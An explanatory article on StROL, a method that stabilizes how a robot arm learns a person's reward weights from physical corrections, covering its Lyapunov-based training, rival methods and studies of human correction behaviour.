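# StROL: Stabilized and Robust Online Learning of Human Objectives

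## How a robot learns an objective from a person's corrections

StROL (Stabilized and Robust Online Learning) is a method for robots to learn what a person wants while the person corrects them. It changes the formula that turns each correction into a new guess about the person's wishes, so that clumsy or biased corrections still tend to improve the guess. Shaunak Mehta, Forrest Meng and Dylan Losey of Virginia Tech developed it with Andrea Bajcsy of Carnegie Mellon University. They released the paper in August 2023, and *IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters* published it in 2024 (volume 9, number 3).

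*StROL* (Mehta, Meng and colleagues, 2023) uses the running example of a robot arm that carries a cup across a table with a pitcher on it. Suppose the arm's planned path passes over the pitcher, and a person nearby pushes the arm aside to prevent this. Under impedance control, the most common way of handling such contact, the arm gives way like a spring and returns to its original path once the person lets go, so the person has to keep pushing until the task is over.

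Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues argued in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017) that a robot should treat a person's push as information. They reasoned that people usually intervene because the robot is pursuing the wrong objective, so it should revise that objective and replan the rest of the current task. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) describes a test with ten participants and a seven-jointed arm, which had to keep a cup upright, carry it lower, or steer it clear of a laptop. Participants used less force and spent less time correcting an arm that learned from their pushes than one that only yielded to them. They also rated the learning arm higher for how well it understood them, at 5.10 against 1.70 on a seven-point scale, but found it no more predictable. The researchers had chosen the objective for each task and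 shown it to the participants beforehand, so the study measured how well people can convey an objective they have been given.

### The update rule

To revise an objective, the robot needs one written in numbers. Its designers first choose features, which are measurable aspects of the task such as the cup's distance from the pitcher or its height above the table. Each feature has a weight that says how much the person cares about it. These weights are the reward parameters, written θ, and θ* stands for the person's true weights. In the simplest and most common form, the reward of a state x is

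R(x, θ) = θ · φ(x)

where φ(x) is the list of feature values. The dot means: multiply each feature by its weight and add up the results. The robot has the features from the start. What it lacks is θ*.

In place of θ* the robot keeps a point estimate, a single current guess with no record of how sure the robot should be of it. After each human action it updates the guess:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + α · g

Here α is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and g is the learning rule, which turns the person's action into a change in the estimate. Mehta and colleagues let the designer choose g and require only that it depend on the person's action. The common choice compares x_H, the state the arm reaches with the push, to x_R, the state it would have reached without it.

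g = ∇θ [ R(x_H, θ) − R(x_R, θ) ]

The symbol ∇θ denotes the gradient, the direction of change in the weights that increases the bracketed expression fastest. The robot shifts its weights in this direction so that the state the person pushed towards scores better relative to the state they pushed away from.

When the reward is linear in the features, this becomes very simple. The bracket equals θ · (φ(x_H) − φ(x_R)), and its gradient with respect to θ is whatever multiplies θ:

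g = φ(x_H) − φ(x_R)

The learning rule adjusts the weights by the change in features that the push caused. If a push increases the distance from the pitcher, the weight on that distance goes up.

Bajcsy and colleagues derived a rule of the same form for whole paths, and their derivation shows the assumptions behind it. They spread the force of the push along the planned path to get the path that the person seems to intend, then added up the features along each path. They assumed that people favour paths with high reward and little effort, and that the true weights probably lie near the robot's starting guess. With one approximation, which avoids an integral over every possible path, the most probable θ is the old estimate plus α times the difference in feature totals. Here the learning rate α is the variance of the prior, the robot's probability distribution over θ before the interaction,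 so a larger learning rate means that the robot is less certain of its starting guess.

Suppose the person wants the cup farther from the pitcher and doesn't care about its height. They push sideways, but an arm with seven joints is hard to steer, so the cup also rises a little. Say the push changes the pitcher distance feature by 0.3 and the height feature by 0.1. If the estimate starts at (0, 0) and α = 1, the plain rule moves it to (0.3, 0.1), although the person meant to teach (0.3, 0). The robot will then plan the rest of the task with a preference for height that the person doesn't have, a third as strong as the one about the pitcher.

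This error stays in the estimate until another push cancels it, because the estimate is the starting guess plus α times the sum of every feature change so far. Random slips will partly cancel each other, but if the person lifts the arm slightly every time, five such pushes leave a height weight of 0.5.

Losey and colleagues call this unintended learning. They simulated a person who wanted a cup carried closer to the table but also tended to drag it towards their own body. Under the plain rule, this person had to correct the robot on an average of 5.24 timesteps, partly to undo what the early pushes had taught it. If a person pushes too hard, the robot may swing between avoiding the pitcher and approaching it.

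### Why the robot keeps a single guess

A more careful learner would keep a probability for every possible θ and update all of them after each push. But the robot has to respond while the person is still holding the arm, and an exact update takes too long because it means integrating over continuous weights and over everything the person might have done. Losey and colleagues note that solvers for this type of problem could not find exact answers within a second even on a toy case with a four-dimensional state. The positions and velocities of a seven-jointed arm alone make up fourteen dimensions, not counting the weights. Even learners that keep only a single estimate of θ are limited in practice to a few features and simple tasks because they need to replan after each push, according to Losey and O'Malley (2019) in *Learning the Correct Robot Trajectory in Real-Time from Physical Human Interactions*.

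In one small simulation, the shortcut apparently worsened the robot's performance only a little. Losey and colleagues compared their real-time learner with one that kept a full set of probabilities. They measured regret, which is how much less reward the robot's path earns than the best path under the person's true objective. On a normalized scale, the real-time learner's regret was 0.62 and the fuller learner's was 0.55. But the simulation had only one unknown weight, so the robot could not confuse one preference with another.

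The drawback of keeping only a point estimate is easier to see with two unknown weights. In *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, Losey and O'Malley (2018) imagine a person who pushes a robot carrying coffee away from a laptop. The push also moves the coffee away from a nearby table. A robot with only a point estimate will avoid both from then on, even if the person would prefer the coffee to travel over the table. A robot that tracked its uncertainty could be confident about the laptop and unsure about the table.

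Their remedy is a Kalman filter, a standard tool for estimating a hidden quantity from noisy measurements. The update keeps its shape, but a matrix K replaces the single learning rate:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + K · (change in features)

The robot recomputes K at every step from its current uncertainty and from how strongly the features respond to each weight. Well-established weights generally change less than uncertain ones. The filter also produces a covariance matrix, which tracks how uncertain each weight is and how errors in different weights are correlated. The robot can use this matrix to seek out situations where a correction would teach it the most or, once the corrections have stopped, to plan cautiously around preferences it is unsure of.

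In simulation, the filter learned faster than the plain rule, even though the simulated people corrected only the worst point on each path, a bias that violates the filter's assumptions. However, the robot was under less time pressure than it would be if someone pushed it mid-task, because it showed a complete path, received a correction, and then moved on to another of 48 arrangements of start position, laptop and table. StROL keeps the point estimate, as do the two earlier methods its developers compared it with.

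### Updating one weight at a time

The first of these rival methods, which Mehta and colleagues label "One", comes from Losey and colleagues. It assumes that a person means to change a single feature with each push, so the robot must work out which one.

In principle, the robot chooses which weight to update by computing how the features of its best path would shift if each weight changed alone, then picking the weight whose shift lines up best with the person's push. Because these shifts are hard to compute in real time, Losey and colleagues assume that changing a weight mainly changes its own feature. They scale the features to equal sensitivity so that changes can be compared, and the robot updates only the weight of the feature that changed most. The push of (0.3, 0.1) becomes (0.3, 0), which is what the person meant. The robot can still learn about height from a later push.

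In the simulation with the person who dragged the cup towards their body, this reduced the average number of corrected timesteps from 5.24 to 3.56. When the simulated person corrected perfectly, the two rules behaved identically.

The rule of thumb fails when a push changes a feature by accident more than it changes the one the person meant to correct. A push that changes the features by (0.2, 0.25) would teach the robot only about height and nothing about the pitcher. Mehta and colleagues point to a different problem, that learning one weight at a time slows the robot down.

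The results with people were mixed. Losey and colleagues had twelve participants teach a robot arm under both rules and told them which rule was in use. When both the height of the path and the tilt of the cup needed correcting, One ended with the more accurate weights, which might be surprising because it changes only one weight at a time. When only the height was wrong, One preserved the tilt weight, which was correct from the start, but the path it learned was further from the ideal height than under the plain rule. Perhaps some pushes meant to correct the height changed the tilt more, so the robot learned nothing about height from them. In both tasks, One made fewer updates in the wrong direction, but it didn't measurably reduce the time people spent or the force they applied.

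### Discounting pushes that make little sense

The second rival method deals with a deeper problem, in which the person cares about something missing from the robot's list of features. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a woman who pushes a robot arm away from her body. The robot has no feature for distance from people, but the push also changes the arm's distance to the table, so a robot with the plain rule learns to move closer to the table. The method One would not help here, because none of the weights it could choose is for distance from people.

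*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) developed the method further, and Mehta and colleagues call it MOF, for Misspecified Objective Functions. Its central idea is that people don't waste effort. If the woman had wanted the arm closer to the table, she would have pushed it straight down. A mostly sideways push is an inefficient way to lower the arm, which suggests she wanted something else.

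The robot first computes u*, the gentlest push that would have produced the same change in features as the actual push u. It then scores the actual push:

β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push, and λ measures how much people mind the effort. When the push is close to the gentlest possible one, the denominator is small and β is large. A wasteful push gives a small β. The robot converts β into a probability that its known features explain the push, and uses this to shrink the plain update by a factor between 0 and 1. The original MOF ignores a push completely only when this factor is 0, although Mehta and colleagues describe it as ignoring badly aligned pushes.

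Because people often disturb several features at once, Bobu and colleagues compute β separately for each. In the example of the cup and the pitcher, a sideways push is an efficient way to gain distance from the pitcher but not to gain height. If the factors were 0.9 for distance and 0.2 for height, the weights would change by (0.27, 0.02) instead of (0.3, 0.1), which would remove most of the false preference for height.

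In a study with twelve participants, MOF led to significantly lower regret than the plain rule when people tried to correct a feature the robot lacked. When the robot had the feature, the two methods didn't differ detectably.

MOF needs more preparation than One. Bobu and colleagues told another twelve people which feature to correct, then used their corrections to learn which values of β go with explicable pushes. Without such calibration, the choice of λ and a second setting can badly distort what the robot learns, and they had no automatic way to calibrate.

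A low β may mean that the robot lacks a feature or that the person doesn't push the way the model expects, and Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish the two. Learning less is sensible if a feature is missing. But if the robot has every feature it needs and the person just has an unsteady hand, the push still contains information about θ*, and shrinking the update discards some of it. Mehta and colleagues warn that if the person is very noisy, the estimate may never change.

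## The stability condition and the learned correction

One and MOF protect the robot from clumsy pushes by learning less from them. StROL uses the whole push but changes what the robot infers from it. Mehta and colleagues used control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with keeping systems such as autopilots on target, to work out how to make this change.

Mehta and colleagues treat the robot's estimate θ as the state of a dynamical system, a system that changes over time according to a rule. For a pendulum, the state is its angle and speed, and the rule is given by the laws of motion. Here the rule is the update formula, and the person's pushes are inputs from outside. The system should settle at the true weights θ*, its intended equilibrium. Other researchers had already described learning from people in this way, but many proposed a learning rule first and then checked whether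 it was stable. Mehta and colleagues started from the stability condition and designed the rule around it.

### Measuring progress

Engineers can't predict exactly where the estimate will go because they don't know how the person will push, but they can still study its stability with a Lyapunov function. This function is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else, like the height of a marble above the bottom of a bowl. If the height keeps falling, the marble is getting closer to the bottom, whatever route it takes.

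For the learning robot, Mehta and colleagues use the squared distance between the estimate and the truth. Write the error as e = θ* − θ, and let V = ‖e‖². StROL replaces the learning rule g with a modified rule g̃, so each update adds α · g̃ to the estimate and subtracts the same amount from the error. The change in V is therefore

V(t+1) − V(t) = ‖e − αg̃‖² − ‖e‖² = α²‖g̃‖² − 2α(e · g̃)

V falls when this is negative, which gives the stability condition:

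α²‖g̃‖² − 2α(e · g̃) < 0

The term with e · g̃ is large when the update points towards θ*. The other term grows with the length of the step, regardless of its direction. With two weights, the condition holds exactly when the new estimate lands inside the circle that is centred on θ* and passes through the current estimate. An update that points straight at θ* meets the condition if it is less than twice as long as the error. An update that points 60 degrees off must be shorter than the error, and at 90 degrees a step of any length fails the condition.

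In the earlier example, the person pushes the cup away from the pitcher and accidentally lifts it, changing the features by (0.3, 0.1). Suppose the true weights are (1, 0), the starting estimate is (0, 0), α = 1, and the person makes the same push four times under the plain rule.

| Push | Estimate before | V before | Left side of the condition | V after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
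| 2 | (0.3, 0.1) | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.2) | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | (0.9, 0.3) | 0.1 | +0.1 | 0.2 |

The first three pushes satisfy the condition even though each makes the height weight worse, because the pitcher weight improves by more. By the fourth push, the robot has little left to learn about the pitcher, so the same movement worsens the height weight more than it improves the pitcher weight.

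Mehta and colleagues call the set of pushes that satisfy the condition the basin of attraction. Their basin contains human actions, whereas in control theory the term usually means the set of starting states from which a system reaches its equilibrium. The basin changes as the estimate moves. It also depends on the learning rule, since a push that fails the condition under g may satisfy it under g̃. StROL aims to find a g̃ with a larger basin.

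### When a person pushes too hard

With only one weight, the condition depends on a single number, k. If each update moves the estimate by k times the current error, the remaining error is 1 − k times what it was. The condition holds for k between 0 and 2.

At k = 1, the robot learns the true weight in one update. At k = 1.5, it overshoots, but the error still shrinks, from 1 to −0.5 to 0.25. At k = 2, the error alternates between 1 and −1 forever. At k = 2.5, the error grows, from 1 to −1.5 to 2.25.

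This explains the overcorrection example that Mehta and colleagues use to motivate their method. A person pushes too hard to keep the arm away from the pitcher, and the robot learns to avoid it far too strongly. The person pushes back, again too hard, and the robot heads for the pitcher. Each push is in the right direction, but the robot never settles on the right distance.

A lower learning rate would also fix this case, since halving α halves k. But it would slow learning from everyone, including people who push well, and the robot has only one interaction in which to learn. It wouldn't help when people push in the wrong direction.

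### What the condition guarantees

Mehta and colleagues describe the inequality as a sufficient condition for global asymptotic stability, which means that the estimate approaches θ* over time from any starting point and stays close if it starts close. They also write that any push satisfying the condition will make the estimate converge to θ*. This claim is too strong, because the condition only compares the error before and after one update.

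Suppose the error in a single weight runs 1, 0.75, 0.625, 0.5625 and so on, with each push moving the estimate half as far as the last. Every update satisfies the condition, but all the pushes together move the estimate by only 0.5, so the error never falls below 0.5. Something like this could happen if the person pushes more and more gently as the robot's behaviour becomes tolerable.

The standard version of Lyapunov's theorem excludes such cases because it covers systems whose next state depends only on the current one. If the robot's update depended continuously on the error alone, an error of exactly 0.5 would have to shrink by some definite amount. Errors very close to 0.5 would shrink by nearly as much, so the error could not converge to 0.5. But the update also depends on the person's push, which can be different every time.

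A minimum rate of progress would close this gap. If every update removed at least a fifth of V, for example, at most 11% of V would remain after ten updates, and the distance would be at most about a third of its original value. Mehta and colleagues don't assume such a minimum.

A push that violates the condition doesn't necessarily ruin the estimate either, since later pushes can reduce the error. Mehta and colleagues write in the published paper that such a push increases the error. In an earlier version, they write more accurately that the error stays constant or increases, which covers the case k = 2.

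The error e contains θ*, which the robot is trying to learn, so the robot can't check the condition while someone is pushing it and has no way to reject a harmful update. Designers can evaluate the condition only in training, where they choose θ* themselves. Mehta and colleagues prove nothing about how often the trained rule satisfies the condition.

*Learning Human-Robot Collaboration via Heterogeneous-Agent Lyapunov Policy Optimization* describes a later method that forces its Lyapunov function to decrease at every training step. That function measures disagreement between agents that learn together, which the training algorithm can presumably compute without knowing anyone's true objective. StROL has no such substitute for θ*, so its training encourages the stability condition without enforcing it.

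### Training the correction term

StROL builds the modified rule by adding a correction term to the original one:

g̃ = g + ĝ

A neural network produces ĝ from the state, the person's action, the robot's action and the current estimate. Training takes place in simulation, before anyone touches the robot. The designers supply the original rule g, a prior over the weights people may have, and a human model, which describes how someone with given weights would push. Algorithm 1, the training procedure in the paper, then repeats these steps:

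1. Sample a state x, a current estimate θ, and true weights θ* from the prior.
2. Find the ideal teaching action u*, the push that brings the estimate as close as possible to θ* under the original rule.
3. Add a deviation δ to get the kind of push that an imperfect person might make.
4. After collecting N such samples, add up the left side of the stability condition over all of them.
5. Adjust the network to lower this total, then start again with an empty dataset.

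The ideal action in step 2 minimizes ‖θ* − (θ + αg)‖, the distance to θ* that remains after one plain update. The paper prints the formula without the norm signs, but a vector has no minimum, so this must be the meaning. In the experiments, δ comes from a normal distribution with mean ε and spread σ. The mean represents bias, such as a habit of always lifting the arm slightly, and the spread represents noise that varies from push to push.

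The total in step 4 is the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

L = Σ [ α²‖g̃‖² − 2α(e · g̃) ]

Each term equals ‖e − αg̃‖² − ‖e‖², by the same algebra as before. The network doesn't affect ‖e‖², so lowering the loss means lowering the squared error after one update. This is ordinary regression with αg̃ as the prediction and e as the target. The ideal prediction is the average error across everyone who might have made that push.

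Mehta and colleagues describe the training as bringing as many pushes as possible into the basin of attraction, but the loss measures average error, which can be lowest when fewer pushes are in the basin. Suppose two simulated people make the same push in the same situation, but one wants a weight to rise by 1 and the other wants it to rise by 0.1. With α = 1, an update of 0.15 would bring the estimate closer to both targets. The loss is lowest at an update of 0.55, which overshoots the second target and leaves the estimate 0.45 away from it, compared with 0.1 before the update. A small average error may well be a more useful goal than a large basin.

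The loss also measures the effect of only one correction. Algorithm 1 samples each estimate afresh and never simulates a series of corrections, so training does not directly measure where the estimate ends up after several of them.

According to the StROL code repository from Virginia Tech's VT-Collab group, designers need to train the network only once for a given environment and set of priors. During the interaction, the robot just runs the trained network after each push and adds its output to the plain update.

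Mehta and colleagues illustrate the effect with a robot that carries a cup near a laptop. A weight of −1 means the person wants the robot to avoid the space above the laptop, and +1 means they want it to go straight to its goal. Under the plain rule, the estimate changes gradually with the direction of the push, and two similar pushes can move it in opposite directions. After training, pushes in one broad region all move the estimate towards −1, and pushes in the opposite region move it towards +1. This makes the robot less sensitive to small slips, but presumably also to small differences that the person intended.

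### How far the correction can go

The network in the experiments has five fully connected layers. A tanh function, which squashes any number into the range from −1 to 1, limits its output so that

‖ĝ‖ ≤ ‖g‖

The correction can never be longer than the plain update. Mehta and colleagues chose this limit to keep the network from overpowering the designer's rule.

With a single weight, the modified update can range from zero to twice the plain update. That is enough to correct for a person who pushes too hard. At k = 2.5, a correction of −0.6g would take the estimate exactly to the true weight. If a push covers only 30% of the error, the corrected update can cover at most 60%. If the push points the wrong way, the network can at most cancel it.

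With several weights, the network still can't reverse the whole update, but it can turn it by almost 90 degrees and reverse the change to individual weights. For the fourth push in the table, the plain update of (0.3, 0.1) doubled V from 0.1 to 0.2. A correction of (−0.2, −0.2) is within the limit and changes the update to (0.1, −0.1). The pitcher weight then reaches its true value of 1, the false height weight drops from 0.3 to 0.2, and V falls to 0.04.

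Some permitted correction satisfies the stability condition unless the plain update is zero or points exactly away from θ*. The limit confines g̃ to a circle centred on g (a sphere if there are more than two weights), and the condition confines it to a circle centred on e/α. Both circles pass through zero, so they overlap unless their centres lie in exactly opposite directions from zero. Choosing the right correction requires knowing e, which the network has to estimate from the push, the situation and what it learned from the prior.

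Where g is zero, ĝ must be zero too, so the robot learns nothing. This makes sense when nobody is pushing, because otherwise the network could shift the estimate towards likely weights with no evidence from the person. But someone may also push to express a preference that none of the robot's features captures. If the push leaves all the known features unchanged, neither StROL nor the plain rule can learn from it.

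These limits hold only if the designers add the correction at its normal strength. In *Robot See, Robot Do*, Mehta (2025) writes the rule as g̃ = g + λĝ, where λ is the weight of the correction, and reports using λ = 1 in the main experiments. At λ = 10, the correction can be ten times as long as the plain update and can easily reverse it. Mehta tested λ = 0, 0.1, 1 and 10 in simulation. When the prior was correct, changing λ among the positive values made little difference, but when the prior was wrong and λ was 10, the older methods did significantly better than StROL.

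So designers have to decide how far to trust their own assumptions. Mehta and colleagues recommend a smaller λ when designers lack a reliable prior or human model. They also suggest that a robot could estimate its teacher's skill during the interaction, then rely more on g for good teachers and more on ĝ for poor ones, though they haven't built this.

### Stability beyond reward weights

The derivation of the stability condition makes no use of the fact that θ describes a reward. Losey (2025), in *Towards Robots that Learn from Humans*, restates it for any learner that uses gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks. Such a learner has a loss L(θ) and moves its parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. With the error written the other way round, as e = θ − θ*, the condition becomes

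α‖∇L(θ)‖² − 2e · ∇L(θ) < 0

This is the StROL condition divided by α, with −∇L in place of g̃. Losey applies it to control policies, the networks that choose a robot's actions, and concludes that designers should shape the loss so that the inequality holds for as many human inputs as possible. These inputs could be corrections, demonstrations, rankings of the robot's movements, or drawings.

Here too, θ* is unknown, and Losey acknowledges that designers don't know the correct policy in advance. They may still know some of its properties, such as that the robot shouldn't collide with obstacles, which narrows down where the learner should converge. Neural networks add another difficulty because many different sets of weights produce identical behaviour. The robot's weights can move away from one particular θ* while the robot gets better at its task, so distance in weight space is a less natural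 measure of progress than it is for a handful of reward weights.

*Stable-BC* (Mehta, Ciftci and colleagues, 2024) applies stability analysis to the robot's states instead of its parameters. It studies behaviour cloning, in which a robot learns to copy the actions in human demonstrations. A robot that has learned air hockey this way may make a small mistake when a puck arrives at an unfamiliar angle. The mistake takes it further from the situations in the demonstrations, which leads to larger mistakes.

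Stable-BC tries to steer the robot back towards the demonstrations. Let z be the gap between the current situation and a demonstrated one, including both the robot's own state and that of its surroundings. For small gaps, z changes approximately according to

ż = Az

where ż is the rate of change of z, and the matrix A depends on the robot's policy and on the physics of the robot and its environment. The gap shrinks if all eigenvalues of A, the numbers that determine how fast errors grow or decay, have negative real parts. The training loss combines the usual penalty for deviating from the human's actions with a penalty for every eigenvalue whose real part is positive.

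Unlike StROL's condition, this one contains no unknown objective. The demonstrated states are in the dataset, so a robot with a model of its environment can compute A directly. But the condition is local and applies to one moment at a time. A changes as the robot moves, and a system can drift away even when its matrix looks stable at every instant.

Stability can also conflict with doing the task. A perfectly stable robot might return to a demonstrated state and stay there. The researchers therefore treat stability as one term in the loss and trade it off against imitation.

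Without a model of the environment, such as how the puck will bounce, the robot can compute only the part of A that governs its own state. In this case, the researchers assume that the environment differs from the demonstrations by at most ε. They train the robot to keep its own errors stable and to react less strongly to differences in the environment. If that reaction were reduced to zero, the robot would ignore the puck. The resulting guarantee is weaker, since it limits the robot's error but doesn't ensure that the error vanishes. The published limit grows exponentially with time, which seems looser than necessary because an error that decays by itself stays bounded under a bounded disturbance.

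In a test of this version, ten people each steered a robot arm through about two and a half minutes of air hockey. Policies trained on 15, 60 or 120 seconds of one person's data hit the puck more times in a row with Stable-BC than with ordinary behaviour cloning. With 20 minutes of data pooled from all ten people, the two methods performed about equally well.

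## What the method assumes about the person

Since StROL's training is a form of regression, the ideal update after a push is the average of the error e across everyone who might have made that push. This has a consequence that Mehta and colleagues don't discuss. Adding the average error to the current estimate θ gives

θ + E[e | push, situation] = E[θ* | push, situation]

where E is the average over all the simulated people who would push this way in this situation, which includes the current estimate. Without the limit on the correction term, a perfectly trained robot would jump after every push to the average of the weights those people want.

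The robustness comes from the designers' assumptions about people. The stability condition determines the loss, but the prior and the human model determine which update minimizes it.

### When there are two likely preferences

Suppose a single weight θ* is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the estimate starts at 0, and α = 1. A person's push produces a plain update u that equals θ* plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. A push of 0.5 is one standard deviation away from the typical push of someone who wants +1, and three away from that of someone who wants −1. This makes +1 about 55 times as likely. Averaging the two weights by their probabilities gives the ideal new estimate:

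tanh(4u)

If someone who wants +1 pushes too hard, with u = 1.5, the plain rule overshoots to 1.5, while the ideal rule reaches 1.00. Mehta and colleagues set out to fix this overcorrection.

Suppose a person wants 0.5, which the prior rules out, and pushes with perfect accuracy. The plain rule would reach 0.5 in one step, but the ideal rule moves to 0.96. The person then pushes back by −0.46. Added to the current estimate, this push points to 0.5 again, and the best guess for someone who points to 0.5 is still 0.96. The rule therefore cancels this push and every later one, so the person can never teach the robot 0.5.

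The bound ‖ĝ‖ ≤ ‖g‖ permits this because a correction must be as long as the update to cancel it. A tighter bound would prevent full cancellation. If ĝ could be at most half as long as g, four accurate pushes would take the estimate to 0.75, 0.63, 0.56 and 0.53. The robot could still correct completely for the push of 1.5, but it would help less when people push too gently. If someone who wants +1 pushes by only 0.3, the estimate would reach 0.45 instead of the 0.6 that StROL's bound allows.

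Mehta and colleagues warn that an unbounded correction could confine the robot to the basins of attraction, so that people can't teach it anything outside them. In the example, this happens even with their bound in place. A real network only approximates the ideal rule, though, and might let through part of the second push.

The large repairs are possible only when people's preferences fall into a few well-separated groups. If the prior on θ* were instead a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the ideal new estimate from the same starting point would be 0.8u. A first push of 1.5 would give an estimate of 1.2, and every other first push would also be scaled down by a fifth, which a lower learning rate could achieve too. Even without such groups, an accurate human model can help if people share a constant bias, because the network can learn to subtract it.

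Even with a correct prior, the estimate can get stuck short of what the person wants. With the bell curve, someone who wants 1 and pushes accurately moves the estimate to 0.8. Their next push, 0.2, points to 1 again, and the ideal estimate is still 0.8. Algorithm 1 samples each current estimate afresh, so the network learns to treat every push as the only evidence about the person. A learner that used both pushes would move to 0.89.

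### Inferring how skilled the teacher is

Mehta and colleagues propose relying more on g with skilled teachers, and the person who wants 0.5 seems like an ideal candidate. If this person wanted +1 instead, each push would have to fall short by a full standard deviation, and the chance of five independent pushes all falling short by at least that much is about 1 in 10,000. A robot that remembered the pushes could conclude that random noise doesn't explain them.

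But it couldn't tell whether the person wants 0.5, or wants +1 and always pushes 0.5 too little, because the pushes would be exactly the same from every estimate. Consistent pushes are therefore evidence of low noise but not of low bias.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove a far more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into actions and includes all of the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof is trivial, because the planner can ignore the reward. The result holds even if the robot knows what the person would do in every situation, so more observation doesn't help.

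Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either. Two very simple explanations fit any behaviour: the person wants nothing and acts out of fixed habit, or they want to do exactly what they do. And for any sensible account of someone's goals and biases, there is an almost equally simple one in which they want the opposite and systematically act against what they want. This part of the argument is only semi-formal, because simplicity depends on the programming language used to measure it.

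They conclude that the robot needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they err, which it can't get from observation alone. StROL's prior and human model are assumptions of this kind, and they leave far less uncertainty about what the person wants than the theorem does. In the example, the robot can learn the sum of the preference and the bias from repeated pushes. If the designers know that the bias is below 0.1, the robot can then infer the preference to within 0.1.

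### When the human model is wrong

No human model is exactly right, so it matters how much a small mistake in the model can distort the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies learners that pick the reward weights under which the observed actions are most likely. Its first theorem shows that when actions are continuous, for any dataset and any assumed model, the person's true behaviour can be arbitrarily close to the model while the squared error in the weights exceeds half of the largest possible value. However, the proof relies on a person who deviates from the model at exactly the actions in the dataset, which seems unlikely in practice.

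The second theorem rules out such people by assuming that the log-probability of each action, as a function of the weights, curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. In that case,

average ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · D

where θ̃ is the inferred set of weights and D is the average KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the person's real behaviour and the model. A better human model then guarantees a tighter limit on the error.

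For a person whose pushes have normal noise of standard deviation σ and a constant bias b that the model leaves out, D = b²/(2σ²) and c = 1/σ². The upper bound on the squared error is then b², which equals the squared error of a learner that treats the pushes as unbiased.

The theorem doesn't cover StROL, which in effect averages over a prior. The prior can make the error smaller or larger. With the two-peaked prior, the error is only 0.01 for someone who wants +1 but pushes 0.3 too little, and 0.46 for someone who wants 0.5 and has no bias.

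*Human irrationality* (2021) describes simulations of people with various systematic biases. When the robot knew the type of bias, it sometimes inferred the reward better than it would have from a rational person. Wrongly assuming that the person was roughly rational hurt the inference far more than the biases did. For example, a short-sighted person may head for a small reward because a bigger one lies beyond the few steps they consider. A robot that assumes they considered both will conclude that the bigger reward can't be worth much more to them.

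A later response to these problems replaces the human model with data. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network to predict rewards directly from people's behaviour, using examples where the rewards are known. They prove that, with enough data and under standard assumptions, no other method can infer the reward more accurately from the same behaviour. The method still requires behaviour to follow the same distribution in training and in use.

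StROL's training is a similar regression but uses simulated people instead of recorded ones. Designers could presumably ask real people to teach a given objective, as Bobu and colleagues did to calibrate MOF, and train the correction term on their pushes. They would have to collect a lot of data, since the network needs examples from many states, estimates and objectives.

### How people correct robots in practice

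The simulated people in StROL's training have random noise but no bias. They also ignore how well the robot has performed so far, which real people seem to take into account.

In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people supervise a robot arm that placed coloured shapes into matching holes. Each person watched 64 attempts and could grab the arm at any time. The robot's plan was correct in 75% of attempts for half of the participants and in 25% for the other half. The researchers also varied how early the arm's motion revealed its target. They told participants that the robot was learning from them, but it followed preset paths.

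| | Mostly wrong robot | Mostly right robot |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people didn't correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes that people corrected anyway | 2.0% | 9.8% |

The researchers had predicted the opposite of both results. They suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and are more lenient with an incompetent one. When the arm took direct paths, people stopped the competent robot with 14% of its path remaining on average, compared with 5% for the incompetent one. How early the motion revealed the target had no detectable effect on how often people missed failures or corrected successes. Greater effort was only weakly associated with more precise corrections, which is a problem for methods such as MOF that infer a lot from effort. Each combination of conditions had only ten people, so the study could have missed smaller effects.

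A missed correction does little harm under StROL, because the estimate doesn't change when nobody pushes. An unnecessary correction does more harm, because any update to a correct estimate makes it less accurate. If people become stricter as a robot improves during a single task, unnecessary corrections would become more common just as the estimate gets close to θ*. The network might cancel some of the resulting updates if the prior favours the current estimate.

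The timing of a correction also contains information that StROL doesn't use. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, analysed 876 corrections by 120 people. One of their models assumes that the person's opinion of the robot's behaviour falls steadily until they step in, and learns only from the motion before that point. It inferred the person's goal less accurately than a model that compared the corrected motion with the robot's plan, but it better predicted when people would intervene, with an average error of about 0.9 seconds compared with 1.2 seconds. They haven't yet tested whether a robot that uses this information needs fewer corrections.

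The corrections can be surprisingly poor. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) recorded eight people with teleoperation experience supervising a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks, over 24 training runs and about 200,000 timesteps. The participants took over with a 3D mouse when they thought the robot was failing or stuck. To judge their actions, the researchers trained a reference policy for each task and estimated how long the robot would need to reach the goal after each action.

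By this measure, the participants' corrections implied 3.16 times the optimal time to the goal on average, compared with 1.91 for human demonstrations. In 30.1% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from success than when the person stepped in. The human's action was better than the robot's in only 52–70% of corrections. The measure itself may explain some of this, since people often chose a different solution from the one the robot eventually learned, such as grasping an object from the other side. But independent errors would largely cancel out over a takeover that lasts many timesteps, so the lost progress suggests persistent errors, which StROL's training noise doesn't include.

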